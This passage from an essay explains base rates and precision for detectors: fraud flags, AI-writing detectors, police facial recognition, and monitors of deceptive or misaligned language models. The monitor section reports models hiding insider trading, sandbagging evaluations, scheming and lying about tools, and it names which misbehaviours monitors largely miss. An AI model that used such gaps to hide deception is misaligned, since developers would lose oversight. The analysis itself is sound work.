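| 10 | 91% | 9,990 |
| 20 | 95% | 19,980 |

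The fraud detector's ratio of 90 is enough for the first two rows. The fourth row is one reading of the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For the last row, even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate below 0.005%. To be 95% sure that the rate was that low, its makers would have to test it on about 60,000 honest messages and get no false flags.

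A detector can also be accurate without affecting a decision. If the bank would read a message whether or not it was flagged, or would leave it unread either way, the flag is irrelevant. With the fraud detector's rates and a cost ratio of 1/20, flags change the decision only when the base rate is between about one in 1,800 and one in three.

When the detector gives a score, the rule should apply to each case's own posterior, not to the average for flagged cases. In the earlier example with two bell curves and a base rate of one in 100, the threshold should be a score of 1.07 if the two mistakes are equally bad. It should be 1.45 if a wrong action is 20 times worse than a miss, and 0.70 if a miss is 20 times worse than a wrong action. A threshold chosen to give 95% precision would be too low for punishment, because cases just above it have a lower probability of being positive than the average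 flagged case.

The hardest part is putting both harms on one scale. A wrong accusation rarely harms the same person a correct one would protect, and people disagree about how to weigh the two. But any threshold for acting implies a ratio between the harms, even if nobody chose one. A bank that automatically blocks every message with an 8.3% chance of being fraudulent acts as if missing a fraud were at least 11 times as bad as blocking an honest message.

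### Detectors of AI-written text

Universities face this problem when software flags a student's essay as the work of a language model. OpenAI released a free detector in January 2023 and reported that it labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written ones as "likely AI-written". The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. A flag multiplied the odds of AI authorship by only 2.9, so if one essay in five was AI-written, a flagged essay had a 42% chance of being AI-written. A flag alone would justify 95% confidence only if about 87% of the essays were AI-written.

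Later detectors have much better published figures. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, said in 2023 that its detector found about 85% of AI writing and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). Only Pangram kept its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy.

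A detector's average error rate can hide large differences between writers. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), James Zou and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were nearly perfect on essays by American schoolchildren.

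| Figures used | Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 5% are AI-written | If 20% are | If 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tool, 2023 | 26% | 9% | 2.9 | 13% | 42% | 74% |
| Turnitin's own figures | 85% | 1% | 85 | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Perfect recall at 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 200 | 91% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Non-native writers, 2023, if recall were perfect | 100% | 61% | 1.6 | 8% | 29% | 62% |

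By these figures, a flag from a good modern detector can meet the 95% standard in a course where AI-written essays are common, but not in one where they are rare. A disciplinary panel seldom knows how common they are in a given course, and a flagged student may belong to a group with a higher false positive rate than the published one. Detectors and language models have both changed since 2023, so the last row of the table shows the effect a difference between groups can have rather than how current products perform.

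Honest students also submit many essays. If a student submits 30 over a degree, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 26%. The flags are unlikely to be independent, though, because a student whose style resembles a language model's will keep writing that way. False flags then fall on fewer students, but some of them receive several, and a panel that treats a second flag as independent evidence will be too confident that the student cheated.

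Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. The university had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 750 wrong flags if students had written all of them. Australian Catholic University stopped using the detector in March 2025, and Curtin University decided to stop using it from January 2026.

If 20% of 75,000 papers were AI-written, Turnitin's figures would imply about 12,750 true flags and 600 false ones. Precision would be high, at 96%, but 600 honest students would still have to defend themselves. A university can instead use a flag as a reason to look at a student's drafts or ask the student to explain the essay. This is a small burden on an honest student and may produce better evidence than a second detector.

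### Live facial recognition

In live facial recognition, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police lists nearly 300 deployments between 6 January and 16 October in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). In total, these deployments involved about 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts, 17 of which were confirmed false.

These counts give two error rates. The 17 false alerts are 0.0004% of the faces scanned and 0.6% of the alerts, so the second rate is about 1,600 times the first. The force reports the first as the "False Alert Rate". In Croydon on 9 January, for example, one of nine alerts was false, but the record gives the rate as 0.01% because the cameras had scanned 7,720 faces.

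The rate per face is very nearly the false positive rate, since almost everyone who walks past is not on the watchlist. It tells a passer-by how likely the system is to flag them wrongly. The rate per alert is one minus precision, and it is the one an officer needs when deciding how much to believe an alert. Other forces' results show how far apart the two can be:

| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False per face | False per alert |
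|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, January to October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| Western Australia, five months to October 2026 | 1.38 million | 292 | 9 | 0.0007% | 3.1% |
| London railway stations, to June 2026 | 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The second row comes from a police trial. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the police put the error rate at 0.00065% and Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) gives the 292 alerts and the 3.08% rate. Both percentages are correct, but the first is errors per face scanned and the second is errors per alert.

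The third row is the British Transport Police's trial, with figures from Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The campaign group called the results laughable, but the false positive rate was about the same as on London's streets. On the streets, the system correctly flagged about one face in 1,600. At that rate, there would have been about 200 true alerts at the stations, but there were none. Either few people on the watchlist passed the cameras, or the system failed to recognise them. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. A single alert is weak evidence about precision, which could still be as high as 78% with a uniform prior.

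The 99.4% precision on London's streets therefore depends on the camera system, the watchlist and the places the police chose. If recall is 80% and the false positive rate stays the same, precision would be about 69% where one passer-by in 100,000 is on the watchlist and about 18% where one in a million is. The recall in use is unknown, because the police have no record of the people on the watchlist whom the cameras fail to recognise.

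The number of false alerts also depends on the size of the watchlist. Each face goes through about 18,000 comparisons, so one false alert per 273,000 faces means roughly one error in five billion comparisons. If errors occur independently, a watchlist ten times as long would produce about ten times as many false alerts. It would produce ten times as many true alerts only if the people added were as likely to walk past as those already on the list.

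*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how quickly such errors can accumulate in a system that monitors 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited, and flags anyone who matches a suspicious profile on at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on any one fact. The chance of matching on 15 facts chosen beforehand is about one in 10³⁴, but the chance of matching on any 15 of the 1,000 is 0.0226%. A city of a million innocent people would therefore produce about 226 false alerts. If the city also contained ten real targets and the system found them all, only about 4% of the alerts would be correct.

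The figures also depend on which alerts police count as true. The London record lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, 2.3% of alerts would be false instead of 0.6%, which hardly changes the conclusion. A true alert doesn't mean police were looking to arrest the person. About half of the alerts led to an arrest, and watchlists include people, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers check for compliance with court conditions.

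The harm from a false alert depends on what officers do next. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests, none of them from a false alert. The system wrongly flagged ten people, and officers spoke to six of them, each for under five minutes. But in February 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson after a false alert. They held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest although he showed them several identity documents, according to the local news site South West Londoner. A five-minute conversation is a minor harm compared with letting someone wanted for rape walk past, but arresting the wrong person is not. Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged the force's use of the technology in court and lost.

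BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in that year were black. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the share of false alerts that fall on black people is 48% to 94%. Whether this points to a higher false positive rate for black people depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were black. If the system had equal false positive rates, eight or more of ten false alerts would fall on black people about 5% of the time if half of those passing were black, and about 1% of the time if 40% were.

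### Searches of stored photographs

Police also use facial recognition retrospectively, comparing an image from an investigation with stored photographs. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an inspectorate's report on this practice. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Inspectors also found that officers had submitted blurred images and images with several faces, and said that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

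The police distinction between intelligence and evidence applies the cost rule. Suppose a search of a database of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching each person. Suppose also that there is an even chance that the offender is in the database, and that the search finds 90% of offenders who are. Although the error rate per comparison is low, the search makes so many comparisons that it produces one false match on average, along with 0.45 true matches. A match is therefore right about 31% of the time, which is enough to justify checking where the person was on the day of the crime, but far from enough for an arrest.

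### Detectors of deception and misalignment in AI models

Developers are building monitors that look for signs that a language model is deceiving its users or pursuing aims its makers didn't intend. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for such behaviour, evaluated a probe, the same type of detector as the one tested on sleeper agents. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in tests where Llama 3.3 70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. Apollo's researchers called the method promising but not yet robust enough as a defence.

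The ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, so they are probably easy negatives. Harder negatives, such as a model writing dialogue for a dishonest character or keeping a harmless secret at a user's request, might raise the false positive rate.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors recognise kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from their training data. Because existing monitors have learned from so many examples that new ones are hard to find, they trained their own on about 85,000 conversations. They excluded seven kinds of failure from this training data, including jailbreaks, scheming, extreme flattery and lying about using software tools, and used those seven as test sets.

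Their best method combines a *guard model*, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations, with two measures of how unusual a conversation is. One measures how surprising its words are to a model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from what safe conversations usually produce. At false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the combination had an average recall of 35.5%, 44.8% and 50.2%. (The main results table of the same work puts the middle figure at 45.7%.)

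Nobody knows how common such behaviour is in real use, so the posterior has to cover a range:

| Monitor | False positive rate | Recall | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe, lowest recall | 1% | 95% | 95 | 49% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Combined method, strict | 0.5% | 35.5% | 71 | 42% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Combined method, middle | 1% | 44.8% | 45 | 31% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
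| Combined method, loose | 2% | 50.2% | 25 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Changing the assumed base rate changes the precision by a factor of 50 or more, while switching among the combined method's three thresholds changes it by a factor of two to three. A claim that a monitor is reliable therefore depends mostly on how often models misbehave. The rows also don't compare the two methods fairly, because Feng and colleagues deliberately tested their monitors on unfamiliar misbehaviour.

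The average recall hides large differences between kinds of failure. At a false positive rate of 1%, the combined method caught 89.7% of responses that tried to control the user, 70% of jailbreaks and 51.4% of scheming. It caught only 2.2% of cases where the model secretly used a tool, 0.7% where it lied about a missing or failed tool, and 0.6% where it wrote insecure code. For the last two kinds, the monitor flagged misbehaviour less often than safe conversations, so a developer learns nothing about either from the absence of a flag.

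Feng and colleagues' average also includes a set of ordinary unsafe conversations like those in the training data, of which the method caught 91.1%. Without that set, the average falls from 45.7% to 39.2%, which covers only the seven unfamiliar kinds. The guard model's average falls from 38.8% to 31.3%, so the combination still does better than the guard model alone.

The false positive rates are also uncertain. The researchers set the thresholds on 2,160 safe conversations, so a rate of 0.5% means about 11 false flags, and the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 0.9%.

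A change in the kind of conversation can do more damage than that. The combined method flagged 97.8% of safe conversations that had been machine-translated into Swahili. If one conversation in 100 were as unfamiliar as these, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 2%, which would halve the precision at low base rates. Developers can fix this once they notice it. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the training data of a similar version cut its false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%, with almost no loss of recall. The hijacked-agent detectors had a similar weakness with tools that were not in their training data.

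*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to look for chatbot misbehaviour in real conversations where the user's mood had worsened. To compare judges, OpenAI built a test from real conversations and staged attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and made problems more common in it than in real use. GPT-5 had a higher F1 than the older models o3 and o1. This supports ranking GPT-5 above them, but F1 changes with the base rate, so readers can't infer from the scores what share of a judge's flags would be right in ordinary traffic.

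Sheahan also reports that conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. This is weak evidence of a violation, but it is useful for choosing which conversations to monitor. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, and one in 500 of the selected conversations does, a monitor with a likelihood ratio of 45 would be right in about 8% of the selected conversations it flags, compared with 4% without the selection.

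How developers should respond to a flag again depends on the consequences of acting on it and of ignoring it. At a base rate of one in 10,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, someone would have to read about 220 false flags for each true one. That may be worthwhile if the true one reveals that a model is hiding information from its developers. The same flag would not justify telling the public that the model is deceptive, or retraining it on that assumption. Like the bank, developers can measure the precision directly by reading a random sample of flagged conversations, but only if the readers can recognise deception, which is harder than recognising fraud.

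### Reporting precision over a range

In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose a way to report results when the base rate of fraud is unknown. They consider video and voice calls in which a criminal uses AI to pose as, for example, a company's chief executive and asks an employee to transfer money. They want evaluators to state the base rate used to calculate each precision figure and to give precision across a plausible range of base rates, with separate figures for different kinds of request if fraud is more common among some of them.

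Their example uses a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through undisturbed, the same rates as the fraud detector. Its precision is therefore also the same at each base rate, falling from 47.6% when one call in 100 is an attack to 0.9% when one in 10,000 is.

Ho and colleagues also propose measuring whether the victim sent the money, whereas most evaluations test whether a detector can identify synthetic recordings. Their main measure, the *attack prevention rate*, counts an attack as stopped only if the harmful action never happens, so a correct warning that arrives after the transfer is not a success. They recommend comparing this rate with the rate when there is no defence, because some victims would have refused anyway. In the cost rule, a flag that fails to change what happens prevents none of the harm, so M shrinks accordingly.

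Two of their suggestions help with low precision. Evaluators who test on deliberately difficult legitimate calls should adjust the false positive rate to match the mix of calls in real traffic, because otherwise the defence will look worse than it is. A company can also run its more intrusive checks only when a caller asks for something valuable, which raises the base rate among the calls it checks.

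The strongest check in their paper needs no detector. When someone posed as a Ferrari executive, the employee asked a question that only the real executive could answer, which ended the attempt. Such a question takes a genuine caller a few seconds to answer, and a correct answer is very strong evidence that the caller is genuine, since an impostor will rarely know it. If a call back costs $10 and a fraudulent transfer would lose $50,000, the cost rule favours calling back whenever the probability of fraud is above one in 5,000. A company where fraudulent requests are more common than that should call back about every large transfer, unless the absence of a detector alert lowers the probability below that threshold.

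Ho and colleagues present their framework as a proposal they have not yet tested, and they acknowledge that they have no evidence that people can consistently label the warning signs in a conversation. The case for reporting a range of precisions doesn't depend on such evidence, because it rests only on arithmetic.

### What to ask about a detector

A reader who wants to form a belief about a flag needs more than most announcements provide. The following figures would be enough to repeat the calculations in this section for any detector:

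- The four counts of the confusion matrix at the threshold that people will actually use. A recall and a false positive rate without the number of negatives don't show whether the false positive rate comes from three errors or 3,000.
- The false positive rate for each important kind of negative, such as non-native writers, unfamiliar languages or urgent but honest requests for payment, with the expected share of each kind.
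- Recall for each kind of positive. An average of 45% could mean that the detector catches about half of everything or that it misses some kinds completely.
- A plausible range for the base rate, the reason for choosing it, and the precision at both ends. The range should describe the cases that will reach the detector, which may differ from the whole population.
- The denominator of any "error rate" or "false alert rate". The police forces in London and Western Australia both published a rate per face.
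- What happens after a flag, what that costs a person who has done nothing wrong, and how many flags turned out to be right once the detector was in use.

Few developers can supply all of these before launch. The last becomes available soon afterwards if someone records the outcome of each flag, as the Metropolitan Police does for each deployment. Where possible, the record should also include a sample of unflagged cases, because otherwise the misses stay unknown.

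### The case for screening with low precision

A detector with 8% precision can still be useful, even though more than nine in ten of the messages it flags are legitimate. Reading all of a million messages at $2 each would cost the bank $2 million and find 1,000 frauds, or $2,000 per fraud. Reading only the 10,890 flagged messages would cost about $21,800 and find 900 frauds, or about $24 per fraud, roughly 80 times less. If each fraud would have cost a customer $500, reviewing the flagged messages would prevent $450,000 in losses.

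Medical screening has the same justification. If one in 13 women flagged by a mammogram has cancer, a positive mammogram justifies another test but not surgery. In the earlier example, a positive sonogram then raised the probability of cancer to about 51%. The first test selects a small group for whom a slower or more expensive test is worthwhile. Requiring high precision from it would mean setting a stricter threshold, which would miss more people who are ill.

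This defence works only if the second step places little burden on the person involved and can correct the first step's errors. A second AI model that shares those errors can't correct them, and neither can a police officer who treats the match as proof. There must also be enough people to do the checks. Faced with 100 alarms a day, Axelsson's lone security officer would soon have ignored them all, and the detector's real recall would then have been zero.

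Low precision can also harm the same people repeatedly. Someone whose face, accent or writing style resembles what the detector looks for may have to prove their innocence many times, and the average harm per flag across everyone will understate what that person goes through. High precision does not remove this problem when very many people are screened. London's facial recognition cameras produced 17 false alerts in about nine months. If cameras with the same false positive rate scanned nine million faces every day, they would produce about 33 false alerts a day, or 12,000 a year, even if 99.4% of alerts were still correct.
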